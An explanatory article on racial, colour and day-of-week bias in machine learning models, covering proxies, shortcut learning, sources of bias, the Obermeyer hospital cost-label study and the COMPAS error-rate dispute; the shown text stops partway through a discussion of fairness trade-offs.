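# Racial, colour and day-of-week bias in machine learning models: documented cases and their causes

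## What counts as bias, and how a model learns it

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. A bank, for example, might give a learning program several thousand old loan applications and their outcomes. The program produces a model, which is a formula, often with many adjustable numbers, that turns a new application into a prediction. Hospitals, courts, employers and police forces use such models to make or inform decisions about people. Researchers and journalists have found models whose results vary with a person's race, with a colour or with the day of the week, and usually nobody intended the pattern.

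A model is biased when its output or error rate depends systematically on something that should not matter to the task. This definition covers racial, colour and day-of-week bias. It excludes random error, which balances out over many cases. Deciding what should not matter takes judgement and depends on the task. For example, the day of the week is a sensible input for forecasting restaurant bookings but a bad one for diagnosing skin cancer.

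Other writers define bias differently. Statisticians use the word for a consistent deviation from the true value. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) start from that definition in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* but find it too narrow. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science ties the term to unjust, inaccurate or unequal results for individuals or groups. The wider definition includes a chatbot's preference for one colour, which wrongs nobody in particular, because much the same mechanisms can produce both that preference and a racial gap in lending. Whether something counts as bias is separate from how much harm it does, which depends heavily on whether the model is deployed, meaning that someone uses it on real people or sells or offers it to the public. A model that exists only for research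 can show that a bias is possible, but nobody uses it to decide who gets a loan.

### Two meanings of colour

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or colour, but does not define "color". The courts and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, read it as pigmentation, complexion, or skin shade or tone, according to the EEOC's *Facts about Race/Color Discrimination*. An employer who treats two people of the same race differently because of their skin tone is therefore discriminating by colour. Skin tone also does not identify a person's race. Schwartz and colleagues note that Americans who identify as Black have skin of many hues, and that the same hues occur among Hispanic, Asian, Pacific Islander and American Indian people. A study that finds more errors on dark skin has therefore measured colour bias,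 which is close to racial bias but not the same.

Researchers often grade skin tone on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the mid-1970s to choose the dose of ultraviolet light for white patients being treated for psoriasis, according to *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021). Patients reported how badly they burned and how well they tanned, and their answers placed them in types I to IV. Type V, for brown skin, and type VI, for dark skin, came later. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* points out that types I to IV are based on the skin's response to sun, while V and VI are based on pigmentation or ethnic origin. Goon and colleagues consider the scale of limited use, especially for skin of colour, partly because people in different parts of the world perceive their own skin differently.

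Colour can also mean ordinary colour in an image or an answer. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers for red, green and blue, so a model can use a yellowish tint from a lamp as information. A chatbot's answer can be a colour too, as when a user asks it to name one. In photographs of people, skin colour is hard to separate from the colour of the image, since skin tone reaches the model as pixel values that also depend on the lighting and the camera.

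### Fitting patterns to a label

A model learns from examples called its training data. Each example pairs inputs, such as a borrower's income, debts and occupation, with a label, the recorded answer the model must learn to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses a loan system as its running example. With records on 1,000 people, a team might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model, and hold back 300 for a final test. During training, the program compares the model's predictions with the labels, adjusts the numbers in the model to reduce the total error, and repeats. Any regularity that reduces the error can end up in the model. The calculation doesn't account for whether that regularity is fair or sensible unless a developer adds a term for it.

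Language models learn in a similar way, with the next word of a text serving as the label. In the first stage, pretraining, they learn from a very large collection of text. Later stages, called post-training, train the model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, and can add new biases.

The label a model learns to predict is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the one people want to know. Lenders use a credit score because they can't look up a person's creditworthiness, and one hospital system used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Inputs can be proxies too. Even the first letter of a surname can be a proxy for race. Using US census data for 2000, Stinson (2022) calculated in *Fuck the Algorithm* that 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people. In 2020, Toronto-area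 school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the real task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The token was a shortcut, and the hospital was a confounder, a factor that is linked to both an input (the token) and the outcome (pneumonia) and makes the input look more informative than it is.

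An ordinary test will not catch this. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all look equally good when tested only on images with the original layout. A larger dataset does not necessarily help, because large datasets contain shortcuts too.

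### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical models that are biased against women for different reasons. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves because the original data had too few of these cases. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women as less suitable than men. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes. His model already had plenty of examples, but its labels were ratings by people who rated women lower, and the new labels had the same bias.

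Suresh and Guttag find the phrase "biased data" too broad because it covers different problems. They examine what can go wrong at each stage of a model's development and use, from the world that the data describes to the decisions people make using the model's output.

Bias can arise before anyone collects data, because even complete and correct records can carry past inequality. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. In an earlier version of their framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), they ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect the fact that women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. More careful counting cannot settle that question. The same question arises in lending, where more is at stake. Black Americans have on average less wealth and income than white Americans, so an accurate model will tend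 to score them lower even without any record of race. Deborah Hellman, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, holds that a lender who acts on such scores may compound an earlier injustice. She considers this a moral reason against doing so, though other reasons can outweigh it.

The choice of whom to sample can also introduce bias. About 45% of the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image models, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it are worse at recognising a bridegroom, for instance, when the picture comes from Pakistan or India. Even a proportional sample can contain too few examples of a small group. If pregnant women are 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, the model has little data from which to learn about pregnancy.

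Measurement of the label is, to my mind-free arithmetic, where extra data helps least.

[Correction: strike the previous sentence, which came out garbled. The paragraph on measurement follows.]

Extra data helps least when the label itself is measured badly. A single number, such as a grade average, may be too crude a measure of what it stands for. One group may also be watched more closely than another. A factory that inspects one site more often will record more errors there, even if the work is no worse. Similarly, arrest records, a common proxy for crime, depend on where the police patrol as well as on who breaks the law. Labels can also be less accurate for one group, as when doctors miss a condition more often in some patients than in others.

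What Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias arises when developers use a single model for groups that differ. Researchers studying the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired local experts to interpret them, and found that general-purpose language tools misread the posts. Some phrases that seemed aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper. Suresh and Guttag's 2021 framework adds the training method as another stage where bias can arise. For example, shrinking a model to save computing power can make it worse on rare kinds of data, because the smaller model keeps what it needs for the common ones.

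A test set drawn mostly from one group can then hide a model's errors on other groups. If a model errs on 2% of a majority that makes up 95% of the test cases, and on 40% of the rest, its overall error rate is only 3.9%. After release, people may also use a model for something its builders never tested, as when courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence. Decisions made with the model then affect the records used to train its successor.

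### A model with no record of race

A lender can approve two groups at different rates even if it treats them alike within each district. In a simple example, groups A and B are the same size. In group A, 80% of people live in district N and 20% in district S; in group B the proportions are reversed. If the lender has approved 60% of applicants from N and 40% from S, regardless of group, its past approval rate was 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% for A and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44% for B.

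The lender now trains a model on these decisions, with district as the only input. The model correctly learns the two rates, 0.6 for N and 0.4 for S. The lender approves anyone who scores above 0.5, which means everyone in N and nobody in S.

| | Lives in N | Lives in S | Past approval | Approval with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 56% | 80% |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 44% | 20% |

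The cutoff widened the gap from 12 percentage points to 60, although the scores are accurate and race appears nowhere in the data. If the lender had instead approved applicants at random, each with a probability equal to their score, the approval rates would have stayed the same as before. But the cutoff matches 60% of past decisions and random approval only 52%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will prefer the cutoff despite its wider gap.

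A model could use the weekday in the same way as the district. If the clerk on Mondays approved 60% of applications and the clerk on Fridays approved 40%, a model with the same cutoff would approve every Monday application and reject every Friday one. A model could also use colour this way. If photographs with a yellow tint came from a clinic where 60% of patients were ill, and untinted ones from a clinic where 40% were, the model would classify every patient with a yellow-tinted photograph as ill.

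Amplification also has sources other than cutoffs. Hall and colleagues (2022), whose work *Position* (2026) summarises, found that image and other classifiers exaggerate a bias mainly when the group is easier to recognise than what they are meant to classify. Those were controlled experiments, and language models may behave differently.

Whether the district counts as a proxy for race depends on how proxy is defined, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes four accounts. Under the first, a strong correlation with race may be enough. Under the second, the input must predict the outcome only because it correlates with race, a test that a postcode probably fails, since it also reflects income. Under the third, a postcode counts if past housing discrimination explains who lives where. Under the fourth, an input counts if someone chose it in order to select by race. The broad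 meaning of proxy, one quantity standing in for another, does not settle which account is right.

### Three grades of evidence about cause

Finding a bias is easier than explaining it. An audit, a systematic test of a model's outputs, often changes one detail and keeps the rest fixed, such as the name on a CV. If the scores differ, the output depends on the name, but the test does not show how the model came to depend on it.

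Explanations for a bias fall into three grades. A cause is tested if someone changed the data, the label or the training and the bias changed too. It is inferred if evidence supports it but nobody has made that change. It is conjectured if it is plausible but has little specific evidence.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a way to test whether particular training documents cause a language model's behaviour. They pick questions on which the model shows the behaviour, find training documents that might be responsible, alter those documents, and repeat that part of the training. Any measurable change in behaviour is the causal effect of the alteration. The altered documents may be only part of the cause, as they were in the paper's case studies.

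A good test also needs a comparison. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on small language models in which researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every training sentence that contained a gendered word. This made the training text about 59% longer and clearly curbed the growth of gender bias. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, they also tried duplicating an equal number of random sentences. That reduced bias only slightly, so the balancing is the more likely cause.

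All three grades appear in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, in which Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied over 780 saved stages of language models. They found that social bias arises early. In one small model, it rose fastest within roughly the first 7% of pretraining. They conjectured that stereotypes are frequent word pairings, which a model picks up as it learns the language. They also found that models preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words occurred together more often in the training text, which raises the explanation from conjectured to inferred. Comparing models trained on different mixtures of text gave less clear results. Removing Reddit posts brought gender scores closer to neutral on two standard tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the same tests.

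Differences in bias between models can also arise by chance. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random starting conditions, scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points. Retraining a model once with one factor changed may therefore prove very little about that factor's effect on bias.

### Intent and responsibility

In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photographs, most of which showed white people, and predicted that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson objects to the broader view that bias comes from data and can be fixed with better data. The Toronto schools' data was already accurate, and changing it to remove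 the bias would have meant changing children's surnames.

Stinson separates the question of where a bias is located from the question of who is responsible for it. Programmers' good intentions are poor evidence that their model is unbiased, and a flaw in the data does not show that the people who gathered it behaved badly. People can also be at fault without malice, through recklessness (knowingly creating an unreasonable risk) or negligence (failing to notice a risk they should have noticed). Stinson puts the Toronto case in a grey area, but judges a 2016 attempt to predict criminality from photographs of faces to be negligent, because the researchers could easily have read why similar earlier attempts were discredited.

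The lender with two districts meant no harm either. But people there chose past approvals as the label when repayment might have been available, kept the district as an input, and set the cutoff at 0.5. They could have compared approval rates for the two groups before release. That check requires data on race, which the model does not use. The EEOC suggests that employers who need such data collect it on a separate form and keep it out of the decision.

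American employment law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, while disparate impact means a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group. Title VII covers such policies when they are unrelated to the job. Under federal hiring guidelines quoted by Schwartz and colleagues, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender's approvals were job offers, the old ratio of 44 to 56, or 79%, would fall just below that threshold, and the ratio of 25% with the model would fall far below it.

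## A hospital risk score that used cost to stand for need

American hospitals and insurers used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same scores, so a ranking by illness would have put many more of them at the top. A comparison of selection rates, such as the four-fifths rule, would not have exposed this bias, because Black patients were already over-represented among the people with the highest scores. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured the gap in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in Science in 2019, and traced it to the use of cost as the label. They could do this because they had the model's inputs, predictions and label, as well as the patients' later medical records. Outside researchers rarely have such access to a deployed commercial model.

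### How the hospital used the score

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who will benefit most. Because hospitals cannot observe that benefit in advance, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, and they buy software to predict who those patients will be. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The 2019 paper did not name the product's developer, but US Senator Wyden (2024) identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

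At the large academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor information and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer had deliberately left race out. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

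Cost was an understandable choice because sick people generally need more care, insurers record costs carefully, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Using cost was also standard practice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools in 2016, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, using records from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the public scheme mainly for older people. For each patient and year, the researchers compared the risk score with the patient's actual health in the year the score was meant to predict. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure and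 kidney failure.

At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. These counts depend on what doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the gap in blood pressure implies a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the gap in HbA1c a 30% difference.

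Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so a check on selection rates would not have revealed the bias. The researchers simulated what the Black share above the threshold would be if equal scores meant equal health. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%.

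The second figure is better read as a benchmark, though people often quote it as the result of correcting the model. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no one can know in advance. When the researchers trained models on other labels, the share rose much less.

### How an accurate prediction of cost understates need

The score had almost no racial bias when judged by cost. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call such a score well calibrated across the two groups because a given score corresponds to about the same outcome in each. The score would have passed an evaluation that compared predicted with actual costs, even separately by race.

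Black patients' costs, and so their risk scores, were too low for how ill they were. Their care cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when patients were matched on the particular conditions they had. Without matching, Black patients' care cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more conditions, and their average score was also slightly higher.

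A simplified example shows how this can happen even when the model has no record of race. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and each patient's costs stay the same every year. A model given last year's bill can then predict next year's perfectly. A hospital has 40 white and 40 Black patients. In each group, ten people have three conditions, ten have four, ten have five and ten have six. The hospital offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.

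| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, white patient | Predicted cost, Black patient | Who gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,800 | Nobody |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,400 | White patients only |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 | Everyone |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,600 | Everyone |

Thirty white patients and 20 Black patients get places, so Black patients fill 40% of the places, although they make up half the patients at every level of illness. At a predicted cost of $8,000, the white patients have four conditions and the Black patients have five. More data or a more powerful model would not help, because every cost prediction is already correct.

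If the hospital instead ranks patients by their number of conditions, it gives the same 50 places to all 40 people with five or six conditions and to ten people drawn by lot from the 20 with four. On average, half of the 50 places go to Black patients.

Removing race from the inputs could not have fixed the real score, because race was never an input. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race, but that reform addresses a different fault. In their later *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and co-authors argue that a model aimed at a biased proxy "will be biased regardless of the input variables you include". They add that if the target is right, race and postcode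 may be worth including because they can improve the prediction.

The choice of inputs can still make the bias larger or smaller. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that leaving out an input can improve a model's predictions of the true outcome. This happens when, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions.

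Distance from a hospital could be such an input. If two patients had equal bills last year but one lives far from any hospital, the distant patient was probably sicker, because their bill was as high despite poorer access to care. But that patient will probably have the lower bill next year, so a model trained on cost would use distance to lower their score. Leaving distance out would therefore help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues developed this argument mainly for re-arrest as a proxy for crime. They also tested it on data that Obermeyer's team had released, and found that dropping some inputs could make a cost-trained model both more accurate about health and more equitable.

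### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data to test whether the label was responsible. All three used the same training method and the same inputs, which again excluded race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

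They then took the 3% of patients each model scored highest and calculated each group's share of the hospital's costs and illness.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

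Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The standard errors on these shares are about 0.3 percentage points, so the difference is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

With the new label, the top group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending but nearly as much of its avoidable spending, 18.2% compared with 18.7% under the old label. These programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital that switched labels would have lost very little of what it wanted from the score.

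A higher Black share is only indirect evidence of less bias, because the table does not show what the right share would be. The developer ran a more direct test after the researchers finished their analysis and contacted it. It repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

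The researchers and the company then kept the sample, inputs and training process the same but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This showed that the cost label caused most of the bias. The experiment did not establish whether the remaining 16% came from the cost component of the index or from something else.

Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores, keeping the same number from each band, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant in their own test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health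 within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

### Why less money went to equally sick patients

The relabelling experiments explain why the score was biased, but not why spending differed. Lack of insurance cannot be the reason, because everyone in the sample was insured. Poverty might be, because Black patients are poorer on average, and poverty can make it harder to travel to a clinic, get time off work or find child care.

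Race could also matter more directly, through discrimination by doctors or Black patients' lower trust in the health system, which some studies link to past abuses such as the Tuskegee study. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

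In the hospital's records, Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialist visits but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis. Late treatment would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not show why treatment might have been late. The explanations for the spending gap are inferred, mostly from other research, and the study did not measure how much each one contributed.

A developer can replace cost with a count of recorded conditions, but that label may have faults of its own. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. If that is more common among Black patients, the count will also understate their needs, though probably by less than cost does. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) also treats the count as an imperfect target. Its re-analysis of the released data found that how well cost indicated illness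 varied substantially between patients who were in the programme and those who were not. Enrolled patients may cost more because the programme gives them more care. In that case, a model trained on their costs partly learns whom the hospital enrolled before.

The underlying pattern extends beyond one hospital. In *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) trained research models on cost data from a public survey that represents the whole US population. The models inherited a racial bias in health, which simple adjustments reduced significantly. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) noted that poorer, rural and less-educated patients also get less care than they need, so a score based on cost will rank them too low.

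### Whether developers have corrected such scores

In 2019 the researchers and the developer said they were working together, without payment, to put better labels into a future version of the product. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to executives at major insurers about the findings, and Obermeyer believes the letters had a great impact. But he told the committee in February 2024 that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". Many developers also still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

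Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes pay only for models whose developers disclose exactly what the models predict. Those predictions would then be checked on independent data, overall and for protected groups. Developers could keep their trade secrets because the check would not require access to a model's inner workings. The check would depend on choosing the right outcome, since this score performed well when judged on cost.

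In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, his December 2025 testimony to a House committee, Obermeyer (2025) again argued that proper evaluation can catch and prevent racial bias. He also cited reviews which found that many medical AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration rely on fairly small datasets from a single site and come with limited information about bias. He did not say whether developers had corrected the care-management scores.

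There is also little sign that hospitals have become better at finding such problems themselves. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) warns that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist wants hospital leaders to use their power as buyers, and provides a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase and sample clauses for vendor contracts. Obermeyer's 2024 statement appears to be the latest direct account of the scores, and it gives no count of hospitals still using one trained on cost.

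## COMPAS and the arithmetic of unequal error rates

American courts, jails and prisons use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. As with the hospital score, its label is a proxy, because official records contain arrests and charges, and many crimes lead to neither. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high rating was about equally likely to prove right for either group. Both findings were correct and came from the same records.

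### What goes into the score

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. Staff answer the full assessment's 137 questions using the person's criminal file and an interview. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the questions identify needs, such as treatment for drug use, and do not affect the risk scores. Northpointe's manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), lists criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency, but not race, as the main inputs to the score for general recidivism (a return to crime of any kind).

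A separate score for violent recidivism has five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work or education. The software multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Northpointe set the weights according to how strongly each input was related to new offences in its study data. Age strongly affects the score. The guide describes a 51-year-old man with several arrests for assault and similar offences, the first at 33, who scores 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

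The final score ranks the person's total against those of a reference group of offenders, from 1 for the lowest tenth to 10 for the highest. A score of 8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

COMPAS is machine learning only in a broad sense. Past examples determined its weights, as in any trained model, but specialists drew the candidate inputs from criminology, and a weighted sum is one of the simplest kinds of model. The guide compares the method to how insurers price car accidents. The dispute over COMPAS matters for more complex models because the same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no prediction, including one made by a person.

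### A score at sentencing

Broward County in Florida uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, judges also see the scores at sentencing. Prosecutors there accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the risk assessment, among other reasons, when ruling out probation. The pre-sentence report included the scores and a warning against using them to decide whether to imprison someone.

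In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because Northpointe kept the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, noting that he could at least check the answers used in the assessment, such as his 12 previous arrests. Under the ruling, judges may consider the score but may not treat it as the deciding factor. Any report that includes the score must warn them that the weights are secret and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

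It is unclear how much the scores change sentences. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis based on state corrections data and interviews, found that risk levels in Wisconsin may not correspond to sentence length, which suggests that judges often depart from the scores.

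### ProPublica's test and the replies

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Its reporters matched these people by name and date of birth to court and jail records up to April 2016. They counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested the person for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court hearings. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% were matched wrongly.

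The main result in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016) covers 7,214 people with two years of records. The reporters treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest. The table gives the counts for the Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
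| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among those with medium or high scores | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. This was 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS rated low risk. COMPAS was more likely to overrate the risk of Black defendants who were not arrested again, and to underrate the risk of white defendants who were.

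In its reply, Northpointe cited the last row, which shows that the proportion of people with medium or high scores who had a new arrest was similar in the two groups, and slightly higher for Black defendants. In September 2016 three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a fuller defence, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, based on ProPublica's records for 5,278 Black and white defendants. They found similar rates of new arrests at each risk level: 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants rated low, 56% and 53% of those rated medium, and 75% and 73% of those rated high.

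They also compared how well the score ranks people. If you randomly pick one defendant with a new arrest and one without, the first has the higher score about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants. Chance would give 50%. Adding race to a statistical model that already included the score, age and sex did not significantly improve its predictions of new arrests. By the usual standards for psychological and educational tests, this means the score is unbiased.

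Flores and colleagues had several objections to ProPublica's method. One was that ProPublica tested the recidivism scores on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or under similar supervision. But Broward County was using the scores on people awaiting trial, so ProPublica's test matched their actual use. Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell sharply, to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to nearly three.

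COMPAS may also be equally accurate for Black and white offenders in one county but not in another. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited research from other places, where COMPAS predicted recidivism better for white offenders than for Black offenders.

### Why the error rates had to differ

ProPublica started with people who had no new arrest and asked how many of them had been rated risky. Northpointe started with people rated risky and asked how many had a new arrest. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation links the two calculations. It uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

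- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group with a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated risky who have a new arrest.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest. COMPAS misses a fraction FNR of them, so it correctly rates pN × (1 − FNR) people as risky. These make up a fraction PPV of everyone rated risky. For each correct rating there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, and the number of false alarms is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

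FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, if two groups of 600 people have base rates of 50% and 40%, and both have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35, the false positive rate is 43% in the first group (130 of 300) and 29% in the second (104 of 360).

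| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 300 | 240 |
| of whom rated risky | 195 | 156 |
| People with no new arrest | 300 | 360 |
| of whom rated risky | 130 | 104 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In both groups, 60% of the people rated risky have a new arrest (195 of 325 and 156 of 260), so a judge can read a risky rating the same way for either group. But the group with the higher base rate has more false alarms and fewer people without a new arrest, so its false positive rate is higher.

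In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. This difference explains much of the gap that ProPublica found. Changing the base rate for white defendants to 51% in the equation, while keeping their other two figures the same, raises their false positive rate from 23% to 38%. The actual rate for Black defendants was higher still, at 45%, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of those who were later arrested again.

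False positive rates can be made equal, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated that matching the white false positive rate for Black defendants, while keeping a risky rating equally reliable for both groups, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who are later arrested again. Another option, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases, is to use different cutoffs for the two groups, but a risky rating would then mean something different in each.

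Working separately, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities and need no cutoff. They considered three conditions:

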